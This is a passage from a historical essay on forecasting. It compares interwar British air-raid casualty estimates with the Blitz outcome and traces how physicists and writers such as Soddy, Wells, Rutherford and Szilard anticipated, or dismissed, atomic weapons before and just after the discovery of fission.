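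Official committees reached similar conclusions. In 1924, a British committee on air-raid precautions decided that the effect of future raids on morale would be out of all proportion to their physical effect. Its evidence included reports that as many as 300,000 Londoners had sheltered in underground stations on one night in February 1918. They may have been panicking or sensibly taking cover. *The Expected Consequences*, a chapter of Richard Titmuss's official history of wartime social policy, finds almost no sign in thousands of government papers that the fear of a collapse in morale was based on anything more than instinct.

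The most famous statement of the fear came from Stanley Baldwin, then a senior minister and later prime minister, who told the House of Commons on 10 November 1932 that "the bomber will always get through." In *A Fear for the Future*, Baldwin (1932) argued that bombers could approach at 20,000 feet or higher, so each sector of the defence would contain tens or hundreds of cubic miles of air, much of it perhaps full of cloud. No country could put up enough fighters to search all that. "The only defence is in offence," he said, which meant killing the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed yours.

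Baldwin's speech was about disarmament, and he was close to despair, though people later quoted it in favour of building bombers. He doubted that any ban on bombing would survive a war. He thought that limiting the size of aircraft would be futile, because scientists would respond by making a bomb "about the size of a walnut" as powerful as a big one. Nobody knew how to do that, and he did not suggest a way. He ended by predicting that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, chiefly from the air.

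Few people disagreed. *The Bomber Saves Civilization*, a chapter of *Bombing Vindicated*, found only one notable dissenter, Austin Hopkinson, a member of Parliament who argued in 1937 that fighting in the air was more likely to save civilisation than destroy it.

### Fifty casualties per ton

British officials turned the general fear into numerical estimates, and because these survive, we can see exactly where the estimates went wrong. *Problems of Social Policy* (Titmuss, 1950) traces them to 1924, when the Air Staff, the RAF's headquarters under Trenchard, tried to work out how many people one ton of bombs would kill or injure.

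The Air Staff based its casualty estimate on the German aeroplane raids on London in 1917–18. Two daylight raids had caused 121 casualties per ton of bombs, and sixteen night raids had caused 52. The staff rounded the night figure to 50 and expected a third of these casualties to die. This was not simple alarmism, since the staff could have used the much higher daylight rate. But it could also have used the rate for the whole country over the whole war, which was only 16 and included raids on thinly populated places.

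The figure of 52 came from 1,088 casualties and an estimated 21 tons of bombs. Titmuss found several faults in it:

- The official history of the air war put the weight of bombs at about 24.5 tons, which lowers the rate to about 45.
- British anti-aircraft shells had caused 130 of the casualties, and a rush to a shelter had caused another 28. Without these the rate falls to about 38.
- More than 40% of the casualties came from just two raids, by seventeen aircraft in all. A single disaster at a printing works killed 38 people and injured 85.

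Leaving out the shells is debatable, since defenders would fire them in the next war too. But there is no reason to expect the defenders' fire to rise in proportion to the weight of enemy bombs. The sample was also so small that one more or one fewer disaster like the one at the printing works would have changed the rate by about six casualties per ton.

The staff then had to estimate how many tons of bombs would fall. In 1922 the Committee of Imperial Defence thought that a continental enemy could drop 75 tons a day on London. By 1934 the estimate was 150 tons, and in 1937, with Germany rearming fast, it rose to 644. To get the 1937 figure, the Air Staff assumed that Germany had 1,710 bombers able to carry 2,250 tons a day and would send a third of them to France, then subtracted for weather, losses and British defences. It also warned that the Germans might try to drop 3,500 tons in the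 first twenty-four hours.

In 1937 a committee working out compensation for civilians assumed that the attack would last sixty days, and arrived at 600,000 killed and 1,200,000 injured. Those totals imply an average of 600 tons a day:

600 tons × 60 days × 50 casualties per ton = 1,800,000 casualties

By then most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the figure of 50 had come from, but they kept using it in their estimates. The Ministry of Health calculated that it might need between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds. The Home Office considered burning bodies in lime because coffins would use 20 million square feet of timber a month. A committee of psychiatrists suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, which would have meant three or four million cases of panic, hysteria and other neuroses in six months.

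Early evidence from the Spanish Civil War made the multiplier less accurate, though later evidence could have corrected it. In March 1938 a few raids on Barcelona reportedly caused 3,000 casualties with 42 tons of bombs, and the Home Office raised its figure to 72 casualties per ton. About the middle of 1939 it received data for almost the whole war in Barcelona, covering 730 tons. The rate was 17.2 casualties per ton, which turned out to be almost exactly right. Titmuss could not tell from the files whether anyone had passed this rate on to the other ministries.

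### What the bombs did to Britain

*Arithmetic of Stress*, a later chapter of Titmuss's history, compares the forecasts with what happened.

| | Forecast of 1937 | Outcome, 1939–45 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of attack | 60 days | More than five years, with the heaviest raids in 1940–41 |
| Weight of bombs | About 36,000 tons (implied) | About 71,000 tons |
| Casualties per ton in large cities | 50 | 15 to 20 |
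| Killed | 600,000 | About 60,000 |
| Killed and injured | 1,800,000 | About 295,000 |

The total weight of bombs was about twice what the sixty-day forecast implied, but the Air Staff was wrong to expect such a weight in two months. Germany could occasionally bomb Britain very heavily, with up to 1,200 tons in one night according to Hansard (1948), but it could not keep this up day after day. In Airminded's *The expected holocaust* (2008), the historian Brett Holman compares a still gloomier set of official assumptions with the monthly record. He finds that the expected attack was about a hundred times as intense as the worst month of the Blitz, the German bombing campaign of 1940–41. That figure is rounded, and his numbers give a ratio nearer 70, which is still a large overestimate.

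Most of the error came from the committee's estimate of casualties per ton of bombs. With the right figure for large cities, it would have forecast between 540,000 and 720,000 casualties from the same bombs. Much of the remaining error arose because many bombs fell outside the large cities. Across the whole country, the war caused only about four casualties per ton.

Bombs caused more casualties where people lived closer together. In the London region, casualties ranged from 2.9 per ton of bombs where fewer than five people lived on an acre to about 20 per ton where more than forty did. Evacuation therefore saved lives even when people moved only a few miles. Forecasts that assumed a fixed number of casualties per ton couldn't account for differences in density, or for people starting to leave a city under heavy attack.

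People in cellars, underground stations and garden shelters were less exposed than the crowds of 1917. Britain also had a year to prepare, because Germany did not begin the mass bombing of London until September 1940. The forecast deserves some credit, because it had led the government to plan shelters, evacuation and emergency hospitals. It did rather well by the National Academies' test of whether decision makers can act on a forecast.

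British scientists began secret work on radar in early 1935. When a member asked Baldwin in March 1936 whether his claim that the bomber would always get through still held, he replied, according to Hansard's *Air Defence*, that "valuable progress" had been made but that he could not say on what lines. By 1940 a chain of radar stations could direct fighters towards approaching bombers, so defenders no longer had to guess where the bombers were, as Douhet's twenty fleets and Baldwin's cubic miles had both assumed. Heavy losses by day helped push the Germans into bombing at night, when the defences of 1940 were poor and most bombers did get through. Night raids caused fewer casualties per ton than day raids, but this explains little of the gap between predicted and actual casualties, because the Air Staff had based its multiplier on night raids.

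The Air Ministry overestimated how accurately crews could bomb. It had assumed that 27 aircraft could drop 40 tons from 20,000 feet into a square a quarter of a mile wide. In practice, crews had trouble finding the right town. In 1941 the civil servant David Butt examined photographs from British night raids and concluded that only about a third of the crews who claimed to have attacked their target had come within five miles of it. German crews also dropped many bombs on fields, even with radio beams to guide them and a target as large as London.

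Panic never reached the expected scale. A review of Titmuss's book in The Spectator (1950) describes psychiatrists with empty consulting rooms and people who, when rescuers dug them out, asked for their false teeth. Officials had trouble persuading families to leave the cities.

The government had also prepared for mass deaths, when the far more common result of bombing was homelessness. It had printed a million burial forms but had given little thought to housing people whose homes were hit. Each ton of bombs on a built-up area destroyed about ten houses and made another twenty-five temporarily uninhabitable. For every civilian killed, thirty-five lost their homes, temporarily or permanently, and by June 1941 about 2,250,000 people had been homeless at some point.

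Better data improved the forecasts, though perhaps less than some scientists believed. In June 1940 J. D. Bernal and F. Garwood predicted the effects of a raid by 500 bombers on Coventry. A government book later said that the real raid that November had exactly confirmed their figures for damage and casualties. But Titmuss points out that only 330 bombers took part, dropping half as many bombs as Bernal and Garwood had assumed. If the totals matched, the two scientists had underestimated the effect of each bomb by about half. They also said nothing about homelessness.

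### Battleships

When forecasters were wrong about air power at sea, they usually expected too little of it. In July 1921, the American airman Billy Mitchell set out to show that bombers could sink a battleship. His crews attacked the *Ostfriesland*, a German battleship that the United States had received after the First World War, off the coast of Virginia. Smaller bombs damaged it on the first day. On the second, aircraft dropped 2,000-pound bombs, several of which burst in the water close to the hull, and the ship sank in less than half an hour.

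Naval officers objected that the test did not resemble a battle. The *Ostfriesland* was at anchor, with no crew to work the pumps, close watertight doors or fire at the aircraft. Mitchell had also ignored an agreed plan to let inspectors examine the damage between attacks. A joint board of the army and navy concluded that the battleship was still the backbone of the fleet. The officers were right that the test had been too easy, but that was no reason to think a moving, defended ship would survive, and a fair test would have required attacking one.

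On the night of 11 November 1940, 21 British biplanes from one aircraft carrier attacked the Italian fleet in harbour at Taranto and put three battleships out of action, one of them permanently. On 7 December 1941, about 350 Japanese aircraft from six carriers sank or damaged all eight American battleships at Pearl Harbor. Defenders of the battleship could still say that these ships had been stationary and taken by surprise. Three days later, Japanese aircraft sank the British *Prince of Wales* and *Repulse* off Malaya while both were under way in the open sea, fully crewed and firing back.

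Mitchell was right that aircraft could sink battleships, but less right about how they would do it. He relied on large bombs dropped from level flight, which seldom hit a ship that could turn. At the Battle of Midway in 1942, American heavy bombers repeatedly attacked the Japanese fleet from high altitude and hit nothing, while dive-bombers from American carriers sank four Japanese carriers. Torpedoes did most of the damage at Taranto and off Malaya. In a 1924 report, Mitchell also predicted an early-morning Japanese air attack on Pearl Harbor, but he expected the aircraft to fly from a nearby island because he thought carriers could never launch enough of them at once. Naval officers, whom he accused of ignoring air power, developed the carrier aviation that confirmed his prediction about battleships.

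### Did Hiroshima vindicate Douhet?

On 6 August 1945 one American bomber destroyed most of Hiroshima with one bomb, killing between 70,000 and 140,000 people by the end of the year. A second bomb hit Nagasaki on 9 August, and Japan announced its surrender six days later. This looks much like the war Douhet described, in which a few aircraft destroy cities that nobody can defend and the enemy gives in within days.

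Douhet's admirers have a better case than the British figures suggest, because by 1945 ordinary bombs could do what he had said. On the night of 9–10 March 1945, about 280 American bombers dropped some 1,665 tons of bombs on Tokyo, nearly all of them incendiaries. The fires burned out about 16 square miles and killed perhaps 100,000 people. By Douhet's arithmetic, destroying that area would have taken about 4,200 tons. The raid killed about 60 people per ton, while the Air Staff had predicted 50 killed and injured per ton for London. It was so destructive because Tokyo was crowded and built largely of wood, and because the bombs were incendiaries. Winston Churchill had warned Parliament in 1934 that incendiaries were the most dangerous form of air attack, when most British planning still concentrated on gas and high explosive.

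But Japan fought on for five months after the burning of Tokyo, while American bombers burned more than sixty other cities. Germany, on which the RAF dropped as much as 5,500 tons of bombs in a single night, fought until Allied armies had overrun it. Douhet and Trenchard had predicted that bombing would make people stop working and governments give in, but this repeatedly failed to happen. Bombing drew guns and aircraft away from the front and eventually did great damage to German fuel supplies and transport, but it did not replace armies and navies.

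Even Hiroshima does not clearly support the claim about morale. The Soviet Union declared war on Japan on 8 August, between the two atomic bombings, and historians still disagree about which event mattered more to the Japanese government. The emperor and a handful of ministers and generals also made the decision to surrender without being forced into it by an uprising of terrified citizens.

The atomic bomb did change how effective a defence had to be. If fighters and guns shoot down one bomber in ten on every raid, an attacker who needs ten raids to wreck a city will have about 35% of the original force left and will probably stop. The same defence is nearly useless against bombers that can each destroy a city. Baldwin's sentence was a poor guide to 1940, when it mattered greatly how many bombers got through, but it described the nuclear age well because one bomber might then be enough.

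So Hiroshima supports Douhet's conclusion more than it supports his forecast. One could argue in his favour that he expected weapons to keep improving and left open what future bombs would contain. He even wrote of spreading epidemics from the air. But he claimed that the bombers of 1921 could already win a war in days with a particular mixture of explosives, fire and gas. No air force dropped gas on a European city in the Second World War, and a lone bomber became decisive only with nuclear energy, which he never mentioned.

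### Scoring the forecasts of air power

The record is complete on the first of the five aspects, the idea. Long before 1914, people had published the ideas of the aeroplane, the bombing of cities and the sinking of battleships from the air.

Forecasts of the mechanism were mixed. Newcomb misjudged what would keep a flying machine in the air, Wells preferred airships, Douhet left out aiming and early warning, and Mitchell relied on the wrong kind of attack. Forecasts of timing were little better. Two years before a man-carrying aeroplane flew, Newcomb saw no prospect of one. Douhet was at least two decades early in predicting that bombers would win wars in days.

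Sceptics before 1911 overestimated how hard it was to build a useful aeroplane, and enthusiasts after 1918 underestimated how hard it was to find and hit a target. The errors about how aircraft would affect war did the most harm. Fear of an immediate massacre from the air weighed on British ministers in 1938 as they decided how far to resist Hitler, and underestimating the threat from aircraft contributed to the loss of two British capital ships and 840 men off Malaya.

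All of these forecasters had the basic science. The bombs that fell on London in 1940 contained chemical explosives of a kind armies had used for decades. The Air Staff had records of what similar bombs had already done to the city, but its estimate of casualties per ton was still about three times too high.

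## Could anyone have forecast nuclear weapons before fission was discovered?

The Air Staff had past raids to work from, but anyone trying to forecast a nuclear weapon before December 1938 had no comparable evidence. Forecasters knew that atoms contain an enormous amount of energy, and they argued for more than thirty years about whether anyone would ever release it.

### The energy in the atom

In 1901 the physicist Ernest Rutherford and the chemist Frederick Soddy, both at McGill University, began studying radioactivity, the radiation that uranium, thorium, radium and a few other elements give off. They found that radioactive atoms turn into atoms of other elements, a few at a time, and release energy in the process. In 1903 they estimated that a gram of radium gives off at least 15,000 calories a year (Kragh 2012, *Rutherford, Radioactivity, and the Atomic Nucleus*). Burning a gram of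 coal releases about half that much in total, while radium keeps giving off energy for centuries. Rutherford and Soddy thought that all atoms held energy of this kind, including those that aren't radioactive.

Physicists measure the energy of single atoms in electronvolts. Even the most energetic chemical reactions involve only a few electronvolts, while ordinary radioactive decay releases several million and the splitting of a uranium nucleus about 200 million (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, *Nuclear Fission*, 1986). A carbon atom releases about 4 electronvolts when it burns, so splitting a uranium nucleus releases about 50 million times as much. Splitting every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium would release as much energy as nearly 20,000 tons of TNT.

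Nobody knew how much energy fission released until the end of 1938, but from 1903 anyone could work out that an explosive using the energy of radioactive decay might be around a million times as powerful as an ordinary one. The difficulty was that each kind of radioactive atom decays at a fixed rate. Half of any quantity of radium decays in about 1,600 years, and half of any quantity of ordinary uranium in about 4.5 billion. Researchers tried to change these rates and failed.

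Soddy pointed out early on that when a radioactive atom breaks up, its neighbours are unaffected, whereas each molecule that breaks up in a stick of dynamite sets off its neighbours. Thirty years went by before anyone suggested a plausible way for the breakup of one atom to set off others.

### Soddy's warnings

In a 1903 magazine article, Soddy called the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that might need only a suitable detonator to go off. Rutherford jokingly suggested much the same thing, and people came to associate him with the idea that "some fool in a laboratory might blow up the universe unawares". Discovering how to do this would be a clear example of a black ball, a discovery that by default destroys the civilization that makes it, but neither man had any evidence that it was possible.

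The next year Soddy lectured on radium to the British army's Corps of Royal Engineers. The text appeared in the corps's *Professional Papers* for 1904, which Freedman cites in *Frederick Soddy and the Practical Significance of Radioactive Matter*. In the passage historians usually quote, he told them that whoever learned to control the release of this energy would have a weapon that could destroy the earth. So some British officers had heard of an atomic weapon 41 years before Hiroshima, though it is hard to see what they could have done about it.

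For the next few years Soddy wrote mainly about atomic energy as a replacement for coal. In *The Interpretation of Radium* (1909), a book of popular lectures, he said that a bottle holding about a pound of uranium oxide contained as much energy as 900 tons of coal. This was a good guess, since fission of all the uranium in the bottle would release the energy of about 1,100 tons of coal, although Soddy was thinking of a different process. He admitted that "we have no hint of how even to begin the quest", as Sclove (1989) notes in *From Alchemy to Atomic War*.

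By 1915 Soddy had become much gloomier about atomic power. In public lectures during the First World War, he said that it might prevent a future energy shortage but would more probably lead to mass annihilation. Sclove notes that the government took no notice, and lists science fiction among the influences on Soddy's thinking. H. G. Wells's 1914 novel The World Set Free, which depicted atomic bombs, is an obvious candidate.

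### The World Set Free

H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free* in 1914. That May, a reviewer traced its "atomic bomb" to Soddy's *The Interpretation of Radium*, in Scientific American's *H. G. Wells Envisions Atomic Bomb 30 Years ahead of Time* (1914). The historian Wellerstein (2026), in *Strange even to the men who used them*, argues that the idea of using atomic energy in a weapon was Wells's own, because Soddy's book never warns of atomic weapons. The book indeed doesn't, but Soddy's lecture to the engineers suggests that he had the idea ten years earlier. In *Penguin Island* (1908), the French writer Anatole France had also briefly described an explosive made from a gas given off by radium. Wells's contribution was to imagine a specific bomb that an airman could drop on a city.

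Wells's bombs are black spheres two feet across, made of an imaginary element called Carolinum. The bomb-thrower lifts one over the side of an aeroplane and bites off a celluloid stud, which lets air in to a substance called "inducive". The inducive then makes the outer layer of Carolinum radioactive, and that layer produces more inducive, which sets off the next layer. Within minutes the whole sphere is in "a blazing continual explosion". This is roughly the self-sustaining reaction that Soddy had said radioactivity lacked, but Wells invented a chemical to produce it.

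The bomb then goes on exploding. Carolinum has a half-life of seventeen days, so the bomb releases half its remaining energy every seventeen days. It melts into the ground and forms something like a small volcano, which throws out burning, radioactive mud. Nobody can go near it or put it out.

A real fission bomb releases nearly all its energy in less than a microsecond and destroys a city mainly by blast and heat. Wells's bomb works more like a fire that nobody can put out. His account of the aftermath is more accurate, because his battlefields stay radioactive for many years. He seems to have given little thought to the bomb's weight. If Carolinum were as dense as uranium, each sphere would weigh more than two tonnes, far too much for the bomb-thrower to lift out of its box.

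Wells also set his war in 1956, only eleven years after the real bombs. He deserves little credit for the date, since he had no way of estimating it and other people's guesses varied enormously. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote in 1922 that atomic energy might come in the near future or after a century. In 1924, the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane expected people to reach the moon first. Soddy thought it "unlikely, but not impossible" that the discovery would come almost at once, according to a book review in The Spectator (1920).

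The luckiest guess appeared in June 1922, when newspapers around the world quoted an unnamed "eminent" English scientist as saying that men would harness the atom within five, ten or at most twenty years. Physicists in Chicago achieved the first controlled nuclear chain reaction in December 1942, less than six months after his deadline. He added that one aeroplane with a 2,000-pound atomic bomb would do as much damage as a million aeroplanes carrying ordinary bombs of that weight. That figure is too high for the bombs of 1945 but roughly right for the most powerful American hydrogen bombs of the 1980s. Wellerstein has not been able to identify the scientist. Many British scientists were making expansive claims about atomic energy at the time, as Wellerstein notes, so one of them was likely to come close.

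### Churchill's orange

In September 1924 Winston Churchill, then out of Parliament, published an essay called "Shall We All Commit Suicide?" He asked whether a bomb "no bigger than an orange" might have the force of a thousand tons of cordite, the standard British gun propellant, enough to "blast a township at a stroke". Churchill had read Wells's novels eagerly, and the Oxford physicist Frederick Lindemann advised him on science.

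Churchill's passage about an orange-sized bomb was a guess. He didn't mention atoms in it, and he asked whether science had "turned its last page" on explosives without giving any reason to think that it hadn't. Baldwin's walnut-sized bomb of 1932 was the same sort of guess. Churchill's passage looks uncanny now because the plutonium at the centre of the Nagasaki bomb was about nine centimetres across, not much bigger than an orange, and the explosion was equal to roughly 20,000 tons of TNT. The complete bomb, however, weighed more than four tonnes.

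The essay also mentioned electrical rays that could stop car engines and "claw down aeroplanes from the sky", and pilotless flying machines that would bomb cities in an endless procession. Germany launched thousands of pilotless flying bombs at London in 1944, although they did not steer by wireless as Churchill had suggested. No one developed the rays. In 1924 a careful reader could have made a better case for the flying machines than for the rays or the orange-sized bomb, since engineers had already experimented with pilotless aircraft. But the essay gave no reason to worry more about the bomb than about the rays.

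### The case for "moonshine"

Physicists who dismissed atomic energy usually knew more about it than the people who predicted it. In April 1914 Rutherford told an American audience that the control of radioactivity in Wells's novel "does not at present seem at all promising". He was right about this method, since nobody has ever built a bomb by speeding up radioactive decay.

The American physicist Robert Millikan made a more general argument in the late 1920s, after the bishop of Ripon had half-jokingly proposed a ten-year holiday for physics and chemistry. Millikan was convinced that "man is powerless to do any titanic physical damage", and he was annoyed with Soddy for raising "the hobgoblin" of dangerous atomic energy. By then physicists could weigh atoms precisely enough to work out how tightly each nucleus held together. The measurements indicated that only the heaviest elements, which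 made up less than one percent of all matter, would release energy by breaking up. Most other elements, Millikan said, were already as stable as they could be.

The measurements were good, but the conclusion did not follow from them. A bomb needs only a few kilograms of the right metal, and, as Badash and colleagues observe, one percent of the material that people can mine is still a great deal. They also note that Millikan overlooked the energy that hydrogen would release by fusing into helium. The British astronomer Arthur Eddington had suggested in 1920 that this process kept the stars hot.

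Rutherford's argument was stronger because it was about an actual machine. In 1932, in Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton fired protons (the nuclei of hydrogen atoms) at lithium. When a proton entered a lithium nucleus, the nucleus split into two helium nuclei and released about 17 million electronvolts. Newspapers predicted limitless energy and the end of manual labour.

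They had left out the protons that missed. A nucleus is tiny compared with its atom, and its positive charge repels protons, which are also positive. Most protons lose their energy to the electrons they pass on the way and merely warm the target. Rutherford later said that only about one in 100 million hit a nucleus and split it. If each proton carries a million electronvolts, the sum is:

energy in: 100,000,000 protons × 1,000,000 electronvolts = 100 trillion electronvolts

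energy out: 1 reaction × 17,000,000 electronvolts = 17 million electronvolts

The machine uses about six million times as much energy as the reaction releases. Building a larger one doesn't help, because it just fires more protons, each with the same low chance of causing a reaction. Einstein took the same view in December 1934 and reportedly compared the method to shooting birds in the dark in a country with few birds.

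So Rutherford was describing a real obstacle when he spoke at the British Association's annual meeting in September 1933. *The Times* reported him as saying that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine" (reprinted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23*, 2011). An American newspaper quoted him as limiting the claim to "the means at present at our disposal" and "our present knowledge". The physicist MacGregor, in *Ernest Rutherford* (2011), considers the remark true of any single reaction. The remark is wrong only if one reaction can set off the next.

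Some scientists at the time thought nuclear energy could be harnessed, but their reasoning was weak. Ernest Lawrence, who built particle accelerators in California, called releasing nuclear energy "purely a matter of marksmanship" and promised to keep improving his aim. Accelerators did get better at hitting nuclei, but they still use far more energy than the reactions in their targets release. Badash and colleagues find the same weakness in all the optimistic forecasts of the period, which assumed that somebody would make a known process more efficient and did not anticipate a new process.

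### Did Rutherford believe it?

The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford was hiding what he really thought. In a passage that Backreaction quotes, Jenkin suggests that Rutherford followed "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" the prospect of a terrible new weapon. Some evidence indicates that Rutherford took the possibility seriously. At a Royal Society event in about 1930, he told Maurice Hankey, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, that experiments on changing one element into another might someday matter to the country's defence, and Hankey thought he meant it.

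Other evidence fits Jenkin's theory badly. Years earlier, Rutherford had written in a private letter to a friend that if atomic disintegration were feasible it would have happened long ago on this ancient planet, and that "I sleep quite soundly at nights." He had no obvious reason to deceive a friend. In a public lecture in January 1936, he said that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities" if someone could produce them in quantity with little energy. He would hardly have told physicists where to look if he had been trying to keep them away from the idea. More probably, he was sure that protons would not work and had an open mind about neutrons.

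### Szilard's chain reaction

In 1932, James Chadwick, working in Rutherford's laboratory, identified the neutron, a particle with about the mass of a proton but no electric charge. A nucleus does not repel a neutron, so even a slow one can enter it. But physicists could produce neutrons only by bombarding other nuclei, which brought back the problem of the wasted protons.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from Berlin to London, saw a way round this. By his own account, he read about Rutherford's speech in September 1933 and was crossing Southampton Row when the idea came to him. If the nuclei of some element split when they absorbed one neutron and released two, those two neutrons could split two more nuclei, releasing four neutrons, and so on. After 80 doublings there would be more than a million billion billion neutrons, about as many as there are atoms in half a kilogram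 of uranium. In a bomb each doubling takes roughly a hundredth of a microsecond, so all 80 take less than a microsecond.

Szilard also saw that a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of the material. Neutrons escape through the surface of a lump, and a bigger lump has less surface for its volume, so a smaller share of them escapes. Above a certain mass, called the critical mass, enough neutrons stay inside to keep the reaction going. Newcomb had used the same geometry to argue against the aeroplane, but here it helps the inventor.

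Szilard may have misremembered the order of events. According to Badash and colleagues, he responded to the speech by visiting Rutherford with a scheme that used only charged particles, in which protons emitted by bombarded light elements would split lithium. Rutherford knew how rarely such collisions succeeded and was appalled. "I was thrown out of Rutherford's office," Szilard told a friend. Badash and colleagues think this reception may have turned him towards neutrons. He had the idea of a neutron chain reaction by the spring of 1934, when he applied for a patent on it.

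Szilard read H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free* in 1932. The book gave him no technical help, but he later said that it was how he knew what a chain reaction would mean. For that reason, he assigned his chain reaction patent to the Admiralty, which ran the British navy, to keep it secret, and in 1939 he tried to keep work on fission secret too.

Szilard did not know which element would release more neutrons than it took in. According to Hargittai in *Leo Szilard*, he considered beryllium and iodine, and later indium, but all of them were wrong. The obvious method was to expose every element in turn to neutrons and see how many came out. Szilard could not get the money for a systematic search, and British physicists showed no enthusiasm for one.

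At least two other physicists had ideas similar to his. Asked in 1934 whether nuclear energy was science fiction, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau replied that it seemed so with charged particles, but that a reaction started by neutrons that released more neutrons would solve the problem. In his Nobel lecture the next year, the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie predicted explosive transformations that would be "veritable chemical chain reactions". Like him, neither man could name an element that would sustain such a reaction.

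### Fission in Rome, 1934

In 1934, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome split uranium without realizing it. They were bombarding the elements with neutrons, one after another, to see which became radioactive. When they reached uranium, the heaviest element then known, they detected several new kinds of radioactivity, each of which gave off electrons. A nucleus that emits an electron gains one unit of positive charge and becomes the next element in the periodic table, so uranium seemed to be turning into the unknown element 93, and perhaps into still heavier ones. Fermi thought it was too early to say so, but the Italian press announced the discovery anyway.

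Much of this radioactivity came from fragments of split uranium nuclei. The Rome group had checked that one of the new substances was not uranium or any of the elements just below it, down to lead, and had stopped there. In September 1934, four years before fission was discovered, the German chemist Ida Noddack published a paper objecting that they should have compared the substance with all the known elements. She suggested that a heavy nucleus hit by neutrons might break into several large pieces, as happens in fission, and that these would be forms of known, much lighter elements.

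Hardly anyone took up Noddack's suggestion. She did not do the experiment herself, and she gave no mechanism or estimate of the energy. Her reputation had also suffered because in 1925 she and two colleagues had claimed to have found element 43, and nobody else could confirm it. Most importantly, physicists had good reason to think she was wrong, because in every reaction observed in a heavy element, the nucleus had lost only a small particle, and theory suggested that a large piece could not get out. Badash and colleagues write that nobody seems to have speculated about splitting heavy elements before 1938, although Noddack clearly had. They also note that the measured masses of atoms already implied that such a split would release energy.

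The Rome group came close to detecting fission directly. In one experiment they covered the uranium with aluminium foil to keep its natural radiation from swamping the detector, but the foil also stopped the fission fragments.

For the next four years, chemists in Berlin and Paris tried to sort out the supposed new elements. They studied as many as sixteen kinds of radioactivity and assigned ten to elements beyond uranium. Others seemed to come from radium. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin tried to collect this radium with a standard technique. They let it settle out of solution with barium, a chemically similar element, and planned to separate the two afterward. In December 1938 they found that they couldn't, because the "radium" was barium. Barium has 56 protons and uranium has 92, so the nucleus must have broken roughly in half.

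Hahn and Strassmann wrote that this went "against all previous experience in nuclear physics". Their former colleague Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch soon explained how it could happen and calculated the 200 million electronvolts. When Frisch told the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, Bohr struck his forehead and cried, "Oh, what fools we have been!" Three years earlier, Bohr had told the Royal Danish Academy that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote practical atomic energy seemed to become.

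### What the armed forces knew

Officers could read everything the public read, and a few were told more. The Royal Engineers had heard Soddy speak in 1904, Rutherford had given Hankey a hint, and the Admiralty held Szilard's patent. Szilard had first offered the patent to the War Office, which ran the army and saw no reason to keep it secret. The Admiralty kept it secret as a favour to an anxious inventor, not to start a weapons programme.

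None of this seems to have affected planning. The British air-raid estimates allowed only for high explosive, incendiaries and gas. In the United States, neither the army nor the navy spent more than $7 million a year on research of any kind between 1935 and 1939. Badash and colleagues' long history of atomic speculation includes novelists, bishops and Nobel laureates, but no military study from before 1939. Such a study could still turn up in an archive, but nobody at the time could have told its writers what to build.

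Politicians may have gained more from the speculation than the armed forces did. Wellerstein argues that Wells and his successors had made the atomic bomb a familiar idea by the time physicists had a use for it, and that Churchill, Franklin Roosevelt and Adolf Hitler all believed science could produce wonder weapons. The speculation gave governments nothing to act on before fission was discovered in 1938, but it made them readier to listen afterwards.

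### Was the bomb missed?

Whether forecasters missed the atomic bomb depends on what counts as a forecast. The idea was in print by 1914 at the latest, and Wells even got the name right, but nobody described a mechanism that would work before fission was discovered. The bomb was therefore covered if publishing the idea is enough, but it is a false negative if a forecast must include a working mechanism. An honest score should include both results. Wells's readers knew that a single bomb might one day destroy a city, but they could not tell whether that would happen in ten years, in a thousand, or never.

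It seems wrong to say that forecasters before 1932 missed the bomb's mechanism, because it depends on neutrons, which nobody had yet found. A forecaster in 1925 who confidently predicted atomic bombs by 1945 would have been right, but with no better grounds than one who predicted death rays.

Someone could have made a real forecast of nuclear weapons in 1934, eleven years before Hiroshima. That year Szilard described the chain reaction in a patent, Fermi's group split uranium without realising it, and Noddack suggested in print that uranium might be splitting. Together, these supplied a mechanism and a candidate material, and the experiment to test the forecast would have cost very little. But Szilard's patent was secret, Fermi was looking for new elements, and few physicists were receptive to Noddack's paper. It is also doubtful that an earlier forecast would have left the world better off.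 Hargittai writes that Szilard was later glad he had not begun his search in Britain, because it might have led to Germany getting the bomb first.

By 1938 even Szilard had lost hope. In late December, after indium also failed, he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw his patent, not knowing that Hahn and Strassmann had just found barium in their uranium. A month later he cabled the Admiralty, asking it to disregard his letter.

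## How well did experts judge the bomb once fission was known?

By February 1939 physicists across Europe and America knew that uranium atoms could split, so the atomic bomb now had a possible mechanism. They still had to judge how hard a bomb would be to build, when it might be ready and how much damage it would do. Many recorded their opinions in letters and official reports, which we can compare with what happened by August 1945.

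The idea of a chain reaction, which had occurred to almost nobody before, quickly became obvious. Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of it within about a week, according to Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). Oppenheimer had first "proved" that fission was impossible. Badash and colleagues write that a few hours later he saw the signals from split atoms on a colleague's screen, and within minutes he suggested that fission should release neutrons.

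Otto Frisch, who had helped to explain fission, took longer. When a colleague in Copenhagen suggested a chain reaction, Frisch reasoned that if fission released enough neutrons, the world's uranium deposits would no longer exist. Rutherford had once reassured himself in much the same way. The argument is weak because the uranium in most ore is too dilute to sustain a reaction. In 1972 French scientists found a deposit in Gabon that had sustained a slow chain reaction about two billion years earlier without being destroyed.

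### Doubts in 1939

By Szilard's account, he sent word to Fermi at Columbia that work on chain reactions should stay secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Szilard and the physicist Isidor Rabi went to ask him why. Fermi said there was only a "remote possibility" that fission would release neutrons and allow a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it.

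One outcome can't show that a ten per cent forecast was wrong. Szilard remembered his dispute with Fermi as a disagreement about what to do. Fermi thought the cautious course was to play the possibility down, while Szilard wanted to assume the worst and take precautions. By mid-March both men had found in their own experiments that fission releases neutrons, probably about two each time.

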